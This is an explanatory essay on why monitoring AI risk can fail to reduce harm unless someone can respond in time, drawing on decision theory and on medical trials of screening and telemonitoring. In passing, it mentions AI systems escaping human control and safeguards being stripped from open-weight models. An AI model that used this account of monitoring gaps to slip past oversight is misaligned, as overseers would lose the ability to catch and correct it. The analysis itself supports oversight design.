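# Why monitoring AI risk without the capacity to intervene can fail to reduce harm

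## What monitoring and response mean in AI oversight

AI oversight means noticing when an artificial intelligence system causes harm, or is about to, and doing something about it. Companies that run AI systems use software to scan conversations for dangerous requests. Non-profit groups and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, collect reports of accidents. Some governments require developers to declare their largest training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. Governments also keep ranked lists of the emergencies their countries might face. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems.

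Monitoring produces information, which reduces harm only if somebody can act on it in time. Noticing a danger and stopping it take different powers, and an organisation can have plenty of one and almost none of the other.

### Observing and acting

In ordinary use, "oversight" covers both monitoring and response. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, try to separate the two. They start from work on company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who found the terms confused and proposed a distinction. Control combines observation with the capacity to act directly, while oversight relies on indirect observation and may or may not lead to intervention. Manheim and Homewood apply this distinction to AI and add that oversight can prevent a failure only when it is backed by some form of control. For example, software that detects an anomaly and alerts an engineer can't prevent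 a failure if the engineer has no way to change what the system does next.

Others use the words differently. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads the AI Act's phrase "effectively overseen" as requiring a person who is in a position to intervene, so someone who can only watch is not an overseer. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since neither side thinks watching is enough, and using separate names for watching and intervening is the simplest solution.

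*Monitoring* means collecting and examining information to notice a danger or harm, and "detection" means the same thing with the emphasis on noticing. A *response channel* is a person or body that receives a warning and has the authority, means, time and decision rule to act on it. Monitoring is *paired* when its warnings go to a response channel fixed in advance. It is *unpaired* when somebody records or publishes the warnings but nobody has both the job and the ability to act on them.

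*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example of monitoring and response. An AI tool marks suspected bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who sees that the tool has misread a scan corrects that patient's report, while a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients. If the pattern is bad enough, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and informs the vendor. If the hospital kept the safety officer's dashboard but removed the clinical lead's power to suspend the tool, the officer would still see the same patterns, but the tool would keep misreading the same kind of scan.

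Monitoring is "unpaired" when nobody has arranged for a response to what it finds, though someone may still respond. Manheim and Homewood note that oversight after the fact, which prevents nothing at the time, can give managers a reason to reduce risk beforehand, help a firm avoid repeating a failure, and warn other firms. In each case somebody acts, though nobody had arranged it. If "unpaired" meant that no one ever acts, such monitoring would fail by definition. Whether unassigned people step in, and whether they do so soon enough, is an empirical question.

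### The four settings

A runtime monitor is software that checks what an AI system or its users do while the system is in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a deployer can inspect what users type, filter the model's output, or read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before answering. When the monitor detects a problem, the deployer can log it, block or alter the output, flag the activity or shut the system down. Only some of these actions are responses. If nobody reads the log, the monitor is not paired with a response, however accurate it is. When software blocks an answer automatically, the deployer is still the response channel, because it made the decision earlier when it wrote the rule.

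*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes monitors that work at several speeds inside one company. Fast classifiers screen each exchange as it happens, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews go through pooled logs. A fast classifier can stop an answer before the user reads it, but a log review can only help later users. The paper also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so even in the most automated setting, much of the detection depends on people reporting problems.

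An incident database collects reports of harms or near-harms involving AI systems. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor draws on news media. Anyone can read the reports, but no one is required to respond to them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) criticizes this feedback as slow, since an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents do specify which authority receives the reports, but most of their deadlines are measured in days.

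Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about AI training runs or hardware above a set amount of computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the purpose of monitoring such resources is to verify that developers build and run AI under appropriate conditions. The amount of computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. An official who learns of a very large run can infer that a powerful model may be coming, but not much about how it will behave.

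A risk register is a government's ranked list of the dangers it thinks it may face. In general risk management, the term covers more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a register as a repository of risks with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans. A register would combine monitoring with the capacity to respond if those owners had a budget and legal powers, but would otherwise only list risks.

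| Setting | What it detects | Who receives the warning | What the recipient may do | Usual time from warning to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitors | Dangerous requests, outputs or actions | The company running the system | Block, alter, suspend an account, shut down | Seconds to days |
| Incident databases | Harms and near-harms that someone has reported | Anyone who reads the database | Whatever the reader could already do | None for the case reported; unknown for a repeat |
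| Compute reporting | Large training runs or stocks of hardware | A government office | Ask questions; more only if the law grants it | Months or longer, if harm comes at all |
| Risk registers | Dangers that officials consider plausible | Ministries and emergency planners | Plan, fund, rehearse | Years, or never |

The times are order-of-magnitude estimates. The companies running the systems have the most direct power to act on a warning, but often the least time. Governments holding a risk register may have years, but a warning that far ahead rarely forces anyone to act immediately.

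### Four ways a response can be missing

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person who can observe a system but lacks "causal power", the power to act on it, can watch a risk turn into harm and do nothing to mitigate it. The power to act can fail in several places, and repairing one of them does not repair the others.

The most familiar gap is a lack of authority to intervene. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asks organisations to define in advance who may take disruptive steps, such as pausing a model's further training or disabling an application that depends on it. Many seem not to have done this. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a survey by Schellman, a firm that sells compliance audits, in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the chief information officer.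 The paper adds that this officer often could not halt a deployment when a risk emerged. It gives no figure for "often", and Schellman has a commercial interest in the finding, so this is evidence that the gap exists but a poor guide to its size.

A recipient may also have the authority to act but lack the means. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people can run copies on their own machines and remove the safeguards with a little further training. The developer may learn of a misuse the same day and still be unable to shut those copies down. Recipients also need enough staff. Sidhu and colleagues note that high volumes of alerts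 need people to sort and check them, so a more sensitive monitor can leave its recipients less able to deal with any single warning.

Whoever receives a warning also needs time to act on it. Manheim and Homewood describe cases where harm arrives before a person can understand the warning and react. *Governing at Machine Speed* uses the example of a 27-second window, which is too short for anyone to notice, evaluate, escalate and act. Automating the response shortens the delay but does not eliminate it. *AIR* (2026) tests an automated incident-response system for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and splits the delay into the time to establish that an incident has occurred, the time to contain it and restore the environment, and the time to write a new rule to prevent a repeat. Checking for an incident took a small fraction of the agent's running time, while containing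 it and restoring the environment typically took about as long as the agent's own work. The time available to respond also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. Manheim and Homewood note that a bank that misses a fraudulent transaction as it happens can sometimes still cancel it later.

The last gap is the lack of a decision rule. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), examined how developers and governments would handle an AI system that had escaped human control. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. A threshold is the level of evidence or capability at which a rule requires action. Without one, every warning leads to a debate about whether it is serious enough, and the people who stand to lose from stopping take part in that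 debate. To address this, some developers have adopted if-then commitments, under which the company applies given safeguards if a test shows a given dangerous ability. A rule also has to name one person as responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring tool, they found two officially designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

### Missing capacity and unused capacity

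A company may fail to stop a dangerous system because nobody there could have stopped it, or because the person who could have done so chose not to. The two cases look alike from outside. Sterz and colleagues distinguish them by listing "fitting intentions" separately from the power to act and the knowledge of when to act, since an overseer can have both and still not want to intervene. When capacity is missing, overseers need new powers, tools or staff. These will do little for an overseer whose employer rewards quick approval. That problem requires changing incentives or liability, or adopting a rule that removes the overseer's discretion.

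*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026 (2026)*, an index that compares countries, uses one indicator for mitigation measures that exist in statute, drawn from legal databases, and another for actual suspensions or restrictions, drawn from regulators' decisions. The second indicator is hard to interpret because a regulator that has never suspended a system may be timid, may have seen no case that warranted suspension, or may oversee companies that behave well because they know it could suspend their systems.

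It is sometimes unclear whether overseers lacked the capacity to intervene or failed to use it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts reports of officers approving an AI-assisted targeting system's outputs after as little as twenty seconds, spent mainly confirming one demographic characteristic. Each officer could formally refuse, but the pace and the lack of insight into how the system classified people left them little practical ability to do so. A useful test is whether a conscientious person in the same post could have stopped the harm. If so, the capacity existed but went unused; if not, it was missing, even if the job description included it. By that test, these approvals look more like missing capacity than negligence.

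The opposite gap also exists when someone has the power to respond but nobody is monitoring. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 127 records of prohibitions on uses of AI and found that 56 percent do not specify at all who would notice a breach. This is a serious defect in a ban, which works by catching offenders, but it matters less for safeguards that apply to all actions alike. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that enforced permissions and automatic containment can prevent some harmful actions without anyone identifying each dangerous behaviour. For example, an AI agent with no access to the payment system cannot misuse it, even if nobody is monitoring.

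### Outcomes and activity

Monitoring is effective here if it leads to fewer or less severe harms. Gaube and colleagues likewise define the effectiveness of oversight by the reduced likelihood and severity of harm. Harm caused by the response also counts, since a false positive, or false alarm, can lead someone to shut down a system that people needed. Reports, alerts and changes to a product's warning label may be steps towards reducing harm, but a monitoring programme can produce many of them while harm continues at the same rate.

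It is also easy to mistake activity for harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. If use triples and the danger of each use stays the same, reports will roughly triple. As an example, they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among users in the United States or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two matching entries, with an assessed harm count of two. For 2025 they found twelve, with a count between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which relied on a statement by OpenAI about its users. This increase does not show that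 chatbots became five thousand times more dangerous in a year, and a later fall in the count would be equally weak evidence that a safeguard had worked.

The question is when detection alone changes outcomes. The answer has to account for cases where publication was enough and cases where people were harmed even though a response channel existed.

There is little direct evidence from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new laws on transparency and incident reporting will affect actual risk outcomes. Theory can identify the conditions under which a warning has no value to its recipient, though only as far as its assumptions hold. The best evidence of cause and effect comes from trials that randomly assign the warning or the follow-up, and these come largely from outside AI. Natural experiments with public disclosure are the fairest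 test of detection alone, because nobody in them had a prior duty to respond. Drug safety and cyber security offer decades of evidence on warnings and what followed them, usually without a comparison group. Case reports of AI systems can show where a particular warning was lost, but not how often that happens. Documents from incident trackers and governments are better evidence of which response channels exist than of what those channels achieve. A finding from medicine or cyber security applies most safely to AI when the same thing was missing in both. For example, a trial in which doctors had no time to act on an alert is relevant to runtime monitors, but hardly relevant to a ministry that has years of warning and no budget.

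## What theory says about information that nobody can act on

In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected result of the best choice after receiving the information, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. An expected result is the average of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Ronald Howard set out this method in 1966. A person with only one option would make the same choice either way, so they gain nothing from being better informed, however good the information is.

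### A test with and without the power to suspend

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1 probability of being harmful. Running it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 200 if it is harmful, while suspending it gives 0. Without further information, running it has an expected result of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the operator should suspend it. A perfect test lets the operator run the system only when it is safe, which raises the expected result from 0 to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the test is worth 9. If the operator cannot suspend the system, the expected result is −11 with or without the test, and the test is worth 0.

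| | No information | Perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator cannot suspend | −11 | −11 | 0 |
| Operator can suspend | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Value of the power to suspend | 11 | 20 | |

The bottom row gives the *value of control*, which is what someone gains by being able to decide something they would otherwise have to accept. *The Value of Information and Control*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, calculates both values for a fire alarm that someone may have tampered with. A sensor that detects tampering adds at most 1.7 units when it informs the decision to check for smoke. It adds nothing in a version of the problem where the best plan never includes checking.

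In the table, power looks more useful than information, but this depends on the initial probability of harm. If that probability is 0.01, an operator with no new information does best by running the system, with an expected result of 7.9. The power to suspend adds nothing by itself, because that operator would never use it. The perfect test also adds nothing without the power to suspend. Together, they raise the expected result by 2.

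Macauley (2006) lists the decision maker's uncertainty and the stakes among the main factors that determine the value of information. Washburn, in *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, also requires the power to act, so military information has no value unless the decision maker is unsure of something and can do something about it. Washburn also warns against measuring information by its quantity. Suppose a commander sees a tank that is probably the enemy's (probability 0.9) but might be friendly. In information theory, learning which side it belongs to removes 0.469 bits of uncertainty, while learning whether its serial number is even or odd removes a full bit, although the commander needs to know the side. A monitoring programme can likewise collect a lot of data that is irrelevant to any decision.

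A monitor can also be too weak to change a decision even when the operator has full power to act. Suppose the perfect test in the earlier example, where the system has a 0.1 probability of harm, is replaced with a monitor that catches half of harmful systems and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. Running the system when no alarm sounds still has a negative expected result, because the monitor misses too many harmful systems. The operator should therefore suspend the system whether or not the alarm sounds, so the monitor is worth nothing. If it caught 90% of harmful systems, it would make sense to run the system when no alarm sounded, and the monitor would be worth 6.55.

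### Better information for everyone

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied the more general question of when one source of information is better than another for every decision. According to QuantEcon's teaching text *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one source is at least as informative as a second if every decision maker who reasons correctly about probabilities can do at least as well with the first. This is true exactly when someone could reproduce the second source by adding random noise to the first.

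A monitor that is better by Blackwell's standard lets every operator do at least as well, but not necessarily better. An operator with only one possible action does equally well with every source, so engineers can keep improving a monitor by this standard without improving that operator's results. Many pairs of monitors also have no general ranking, because which one is better depends on what the recipient can do. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) showed that when there are only two possibilities, such as harmful and safe, the comparison depends on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. A monitor that misses less but raises more false alarms may suit an operator who can pause a system with little disruption and be useless to one for whom every pause is very disruptive.

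Public health has had a practical version of this rule for decades. In *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, written for the World Health Organization, Wilson and Jungner (1968) set out ten principles for programmes that look for disease in people who feel well. They call one of these perhaps the most important, that doctors should have an accepted treatment for the disease. They also call for available facilities for diagnosis and treatment, an early stage at which doctors can recognise the disease, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. These principles correspond closely to the means, time and decision rule of a response channel. Wilson and Jungner hardly discuss authority, presumably because a doctor already has it once the patient agrees.

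Wilson and Jungner used lung cancer as one of their warnings about screening. Chest X-rays could find tumours before symptoms appeared, but in at least one survey the patients' prospects were little if any better than those of people diagnosed later. Telling people they have a disease that earlier treatment does not help can harm them. Wilson and Jungner also describe the reverse case, in which treatment makes detection unnecessary. Where nearly everyone has parasitic worms, it may be best to treat the whole population without testing, since the test would hardly change whom doctors treat.

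### The chain from detection to prevention

A warning has to get through several steps before it prevents anything. The simplest model multiplies the chances of getting through each one:

**share of harm prevented = P(detected) × P(response available in time) × P(response works)**

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The figures below are invented to show how the model behaves.

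| | Detected | Response available in time | Response works | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 14.4% |
| Better detection | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 15.8% |
| Response available more often | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43.2% |

Even perfect detection would prevent only 16% of the harm here, because for four in five warnings, nobody would be able to respond in time. Spending on detection can be the better choice in other cases. If detection were 0.1 and availability 0.9, the system would prevent 7.2% of harm, and tripling detection would triple that. The best investment depends on which probability is low and how much it would cost to raise it.

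Dividing oversight into more steps makes success look less likely. Gaube and colleagues list having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly as preconditions for successful monitoring. For intervention, they add that the overseer must be able to act and that the action must be feasible in the circumstances. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

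Public agencies face a similar choice between better detection and more capacity when they look for people who need help. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) measure success by the share of people in need whom an agency screens. An agency that wants to find the poorest 5% of a population but can screen only 1% will find at most a fifth of them, even with perfect predictions. The paper's *prediction-access ratio* compares the two investments by dividing the gain from a small increase in capacity by the gain from an equally small improvement in prediction.

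In a basic statistical model, screening slightly more people helps at least as much as slightly improving prediction when the predictor explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and the agency can't screen more people than are in need. Improving prediction helps more when the predictor explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and capacity matches need. The pattern also appeared in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Even where screening more people helps more, it may not be the better investment, because extra staff may cost much more than a better model. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) weighs these benefits against their costs to identify when a predictor is already good enough and the money should go to reaching more people.

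Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. This is reasonable for an employment office with staff to spare, but less so for a team reviewing AI alerts, where each false positive takes time from a real case.

### When alerts outnumber reviewers

Wilson and Jungner give an example of how a more sensitive test adds to a clinic's work. Of 100 women, 20 have anaemia. A test that flags anyone with 10 grams or less of haemoglobin per 100 millilitres of blood picks out 17 women, 15 of whom have anaemia. With the cut-off raised to 12 grams, the test picks out 29 women, 19 of whom have anaemia, so the clinic finds four more cases but has twelve more women to examine.

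A clinic with enough doctors can absorb this. But suppose a company receives 500 alerts a day and its staff can review 200. The backlog grows by 300 a day and reaches 3,000 after ten days. If staff review alerts in the order they arrive, a new one then waits 15 days. With a more sensitive monitor that produces 600 alerts a day, the backlog after ten days is 4,000 and the wait is 20 days. In the chain model, the more sensitive monitor raises the probability of detection but lowers the probability of a response in time, so the company can't set the two independently.

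Reviewing alerts in a different order helps some people but leaves others worse off. If harm usually follows within a day, taking the newest alerts first means 200 alerts a day get a timely review and the other 300 don't. Sorting by severity is better if the company can tell which alerts are severe. No ordering increases the number of reviews, so the company needs more reviewers, fewer alerts, or automatic responses that don't wait for a reviewer.

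It can even be a mistake to generate just enough alerts to keep everyone busy. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) model services where being flagged by an algorithm makes people more likely to ask for help. In their example, 10% of people ask without a flag and 60% ask with one, so flagging the 40 highest-scoring people out of 100 leads to an expected 30 requests. If the service has only ten places and gives them out at random, it does better to flag 30 people, because lower-value requests take places from higher-value ones. In this case, flagging fewer people raises the average score of those served only slightly, from about 0.70 to 0.71.

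In a simulation that Chan and colleagues based on a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in eight hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best threshold achieved. A predictor that scored lower on a standard measure of accuracy also outperformed a higher-scoring one by up to 22.8% when each used its best threshold. These figures measure how many patients who need care receive it in the simulation, not whether real patients would survive more often.

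### Watching as a deterrent

Monitoring can also prevent harm before there is anything to warn about, if people behave better because they expect consequences if they are caught. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats a potential offender as someone who compares the expected benefit of an offence with the benefit of doing something else. For a person who neither likes nor dislikes risk, punishment deters only if its probability multiplied by its size exceeds the gain from offending.

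In Becker's model of deterrence, the expected sanction is the probability of conviction times the sanction. The common summary, which uses the probability of detection instead, is right only if detection always leads to punishment. Suppose an offender gains 10 from an offence and loses 100 if punished. A monitor detects 90% of offences, but the authorities punish only 5% of those it detects. The expected sanction is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is less than the gain, so the offender is not deterred. Perfect detection would raise the expected sanction only to 5, while punishing 20% of detected offences, with detection still at 90%, would raise it to 18, enough to deter.

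A harsher sanction could do the same at little apparent cost, since it needs no extra police or courts. But Becker points out that judges and juries may then be unwilling to convict. A regulator whose only sanction is to withdraw a product that millions of people use could have the same difficulty. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment affects offenders more than its severity. In his model, this holds only if offenders like taking risks.

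Deterrence also works only when somebody is making a choice. It can make a company test its system more carefully, but it can't directly prevent an accident that nobody at the company foresaw.

### When unpaired monitoring can still help

In the suspension example, the information has zero value for one operator making one decision. It may still be worth something to other people, or to the same operator later.

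Publication can reach outsiders who have their own ways to act. Customers can leave, insurers can raise premiums, and engineers at another company can check their own product for the same fault. If 100 readers each have a 1% chance of acting, independently of one another, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Having more readers therefore helps when one reader's action is enough. It doesn't help if only the operator can switch the system off and readers have no way to put pressure on the operator. Publication alone has changed behaviour in some cases, but readers in those cases generally had some way to act or to press the operator to act.

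Monitoring can be effective even when nobody has arranged a response in advance, if those being monitored expect sanctions. A company may fix a fault because it fears a lawsuit that no one has yet planned. Becker's condition still applies, so the lawsuit has to be a realistic possibility.

Information that arrives too late for one case may still help in later ones. Wilson and Jungner distinguish case-finding, which aims to bring patients to treatment, from surveys, which mainly aim to learn how common a disease is and how it develops. A survey can be worthwhile before any treatment exists, because it may help researchers find one. They add that early treatment should be tested before doctors generally come to believe that it works. After that, withholding it from a comparison group seems unethical, and the belief passes into "folklore" untested. Learning from failure also requires a chance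 to try again. An engineer can use the record of a crashed service to build a better one, but such a record is no help if the first failure does permanent damage on a very large scale.

The last exception is political, because records of harm that nobody could stop may persuade a legislature to create the power to intervene. In the suspension example, that power is worth 20 to an operator who has the perfect test. If publishing the records makes the legislature 10 percentage points more likely to grant it, publication is worth 2 for each future system of that kind. This may be the best argument for monitoring where no response exists yet. But the legislature must act before the harm that matters most occurs, and the monitoring organisation does not control whether or when it does.

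### How monitoring can make things worse

Under the standard theory, free information can't make its recipient worse off, because the recipient can always ignore it. *The Value of Environmental Information without Control of Subsequent Decisions* (von Winterfeldt, Kavet and colleagues, 2012) shows that this may not hold when one organisation collects the information and another decides what to do. The paper examines research on the health effects of electromagnetic fields from power lines, where a research group funds the studies and a regulator makes the policy. The information can have a negative value to the group that paid for it, though its value is positive when the research has low error rates.

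An organisation can do damage by publishing weak warnings to people who act on all of them, as the suspension example shows. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.01, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful systems but raises false alarms on 20% of safe ones. After an alarm, the chance that the system is harmful is still only about 4%, so running it remains the better choice. An official who suspends the system at every alarm lowers the expected result from 7.9 to 7.7. If the false alarm rate falls to 5%, the same official raises the expected result from 7.9 to 9.2.

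Monitoring can also provide false reassurance. In medicine, Wilson and Jungner note the danger that mass screening will spread a false sense of security. In AI oversight, Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. The hurried targeting approvals described in *Signals in the Noise* could create the same illusion. The damage comes from what people do once they feel safe. If monitoring prevents 14.4% of harm, as at the start of the chain example, and a company responds by using the system 17% more, total harm returns to its original level. If use grows further, the system does more harm in total than it did before monitoring.

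Adding overseers can reduce the chance that anyone acts, because each may assume that another will. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk in their hiring example but did not measure it. Suppose one overseer working alone would respond to 80% of serious warnings. If the company adds a second overseer and each then responds independently to only 40%, at least one of them will respond to 64% of the warnings, down from 80%.

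Monitoring also competes with response for money and attention. Wilson and Jungner report that in the early years of mass screening, there was concern that its costs would lead to neglect of other medical care. In the chain example, moving staff from response to monitoring might raise detection from 0.9 to 0.99. If this lowers the availability of a response only from 0.2 to 0.18, the share of harm prevented falls slightly, to 14.3%. Managers may not notice the decline, because detection is much easier to measure than prevented harm.

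### What the models leave out

Calculations of the value of information rest on the assumptions that people know the relevant probabilities and then make the best choice. Neither assumption is reliable for decisions about AI risk. An operator rarely has grounds for saying that the chance of harm is 0.1 rather than 0.02. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that when probabilities are not well specified, information can have a negative value, depending on the decision maker's attitude to that uncertainty. People also misread or ignore warnings, so the calculated value is better understood as an upper limit on what information could achieve.

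The chain model uses averages, which hide differences between incidents. Suppose half of all incidents are slow. The monitor catches all of these, and a response is available in time for 40%. The other half are fast. The monitor catches 80% of these, but nobody can respond to any of them in time. Average detection is 0.9 and average availability is 0.2, the same as in the starting example. Yet perfect detection would prevent no additional harm, because all the missed incidents are fast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues against multiplying one universal set of risk factors for a similar reason, since different factors matter in different routes to catastrophe. It is safest to apply the chain model to one kind of incident at a time.

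The theory assumes that a response either works or fails, but a late response may still limit the damage. It ignores the cost of responding. It also assumes that the danger stays fixed, although a person who knows what a monitor looks for can try something else, so that detection falls after the monitor is installed. Theory can't determine how large any of these effects are, but randomised trials can estimate some of them.

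## Randomised trials of alerts, screening and attendance checks

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign an intervention at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The ideal trial here would monitor everyone in the same way and randomise which warnings reach someone who can act on them. If one group then suffered less harm, the response would be the reason. Such trials are rare, and most compare monitoring with no monitoring, or a package of monitoring and response with ordinary care. When a package works, the result doesn't show which part mattered.

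### Depression screening

Doctors can screen for depression by asking every patient to fill in a short questionnaire. Gilbody and colleagues reviewed 16 randomised trials in which research staff handed out the questionnaires and passed the results to clinicians. The trials gave clinicians little other support, such as training or a nurse to manage cases.

*Depression Screening and Treatment Among Nonpregnant Women of Reproductive Age* reports that in seven trials with general groups of patients, clinicians who received patients' screening scores were no more likely to recognise depression (a relative risk of 1.03, where 1 means no difference). In four trials with high-risk patients, screening raised recognition by 67%. Across ten trials, screened patients were about 30% more likely to receive some treatment, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with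 the data) ran from 3% less likely to 76% more likely. Five trials measured patients' depression, and their pooled results showed no effect.

An earlier review, by Gilbody in 2001, suggests one reason why the warnings achieved so little. According to *Analysis of decisions made in meta-analyses of depression screening*, four trials with 2,457 participants found no overall rise in recognition of depression when clinicians received every patient's score. In two trials where researchers passed on only the high scores, clinicians recognised more cases but didn't treat more patients.

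The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on preventive care, nevertheless supports screening for depression. *Collaborative care for depression in general practice*, the plan for a Danish trial, attributes the disagreement partly to the task force including studies in which treatment follows screening. The plan also cites a study in which only 17 of 1,687 people (1%) started treatment for major depression because of screening.

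Trials of screening combined with treatment can't quite establish that the screening itself helps. Suppose a clinic starts screening and also hires nurses to follow up depressed patients. If patients improve, the nurses may have helped people whose depression the doctors already knew about, in which case the screening added nothing. A better test would offer both groups the same treatment and screen only one of them. *Screening for depression among the general adult population*, written to inform Canadian guidelines, looked for trials that compared screening with no screening. Its searches up to May 2020 found only three, and these were too different to combine.

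Treatment may also fail to help the people whom screening finds. *Depression Outcomes in Adults Attending Family Practice Were Not Improved by Screening* reports a 12-week trial in which neither screening, nor stepped care (starting with light treatment and adding more if needed), nor online therapy did better than the comparison groups. The paper reports problems with its methods and suggests that most patients with symptoms had mild depression, much of which would have gone away by itself. The evidence that screening scores alone do little is therefore stronger than the evidence that organised care makes screening worthwhile.

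### Monitoring heart patients at home

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. The condition often worsens gradually, so doctors may have time to respond to early signs. Two large trials of home monitoring reached opposite results.

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports the Tele-HF trial, which randomly assigned 1,653 recently hospitalised patients to telephone monitoring or usual care. Monitored patients called an automated system daily to enter their weight and symptoms. Within 180 days, 52.3% of them had died or returned to hospital, compared with 51.5% of patients in usual care. The death rates were also similar, at 11.1% and 11.4%.

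Tele-HF tested monitoring combined with a required response. Certain answers triggered a flag, and the cardiology practices had to contact each flagged patient and document what they did. The system produced 29,163 flags, with a median of 21 per patient. Every two to three weeks, staff at Yale looked for flags without a documented response and contacted the practices about them. Doctors adjusted medication, advised patients about their diet and arranged appointments, but outcomes did not improve. Clinicians did not record these actions systematically, so the trial can't show how quickly or how well they responded.

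The same research group had run a small trial at one site in which remote monitoring reduced readmissions by 44 percentage points. That programme relied on a single, highly skilled nurse. Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether an automated system that sent information to patients' usual clinicians could do as well on a larger scale, and it did not. The researchers anticipated that patients might delay seeking urgent help if they believed someone was watching their data, so they told patients to contact their clinicians directly in an emergency. The practices reported no adverse events.

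The second trial, TIM-HF2, took place in Germany. Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)*, analysed 1,538 patients, about half of whom sent daily measurements to a medical centre in Berlin. Monitored patients lost an average of 17.8 days a year to death or unplanned hospital stays for heart or circulation problems, compared with 24.2 days in usual care. Sixty-one monitored patients died, compared with 89 in usual care, a 30% lower death rate (hazard ratio 0.70).

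The Berlin centre had doctors available at all hours, but that was far from the only difference between the trials.

| | Tele-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|
| Country and enrolment | United States, 2006–2009 | Germany, 2013–2017 |
| Typical age | 61 | 70 |
| Last hospital stay for heart failure | Within 30 days | Within 12 months |
| Major depression | Not a reason for exclusion | Excluded |
| Information collected | Symptoms and weight, by telephone keypad | Weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm, blood oxygen and self-rated health |
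| Use of the system | 14% never used it; among the rest, 55% still called at least three times a week by week 26 | 97% sent data on at least 70% of days |
| Who reviewed the data | Staff at each practice, on weekdays | Doctors and nurses at one centre, with medical cover day and night |
| Other support | Educational materials for both groups | Monthly nurse calls and patient education for the monitored group |
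| Follow-up | 180 days | Up to 393 days |

Staff at the Berlin centre received just over a million measurements and reviewed patients' cases 38,694 times. They made 3,546 changes to medication, roughly one for every 289 measurements, and arranged 70 unplanned hospital admissions. Koehler and colleagues believe that using the data to guide treatment contributed to the trial's success. This is plausible, but the trial had no group that used the same devices without the centre. The benefit is also statistically uncertain, because the confidence interval for the main outcome ran from a 35% reduction to no reduction, and the interval for a second analysis of mortality included a small increase.

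*Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first TIM-HF trial also had a medical centre working around the clock, but did not reduce deaths. The researchers looked for the patients who seemed to have benefited and used the findings to decide whom to enrol in TIM-HF2. So a well-staffed response was not enough by itself, and TIM-HF2 may owe its success as much to choosing suitable patients.

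Spethmann and colleagues, who include the leader of both TIM-HF trials, also describe a trial in which the response to alerts often did not happen as planned. In OptiLink-HF, 1,002 patients had implanted heart devices that could detect fluid building up in the chest. With telemonitoring on, the device sent an alert, and doctors had two working days to respond by following a set procedure. The trial found no reduction in deaths or hospital admissions for heart and circulation problems. About 24% of the alerts never reached the doctors. In 40% of cases the response was inappropriate, for example because nobody contacted the patient (12.4%) or the contact came too late (10.8%). If the 40% refers only to alerts that arrived, fewer than half of all alerts led to a proper response.

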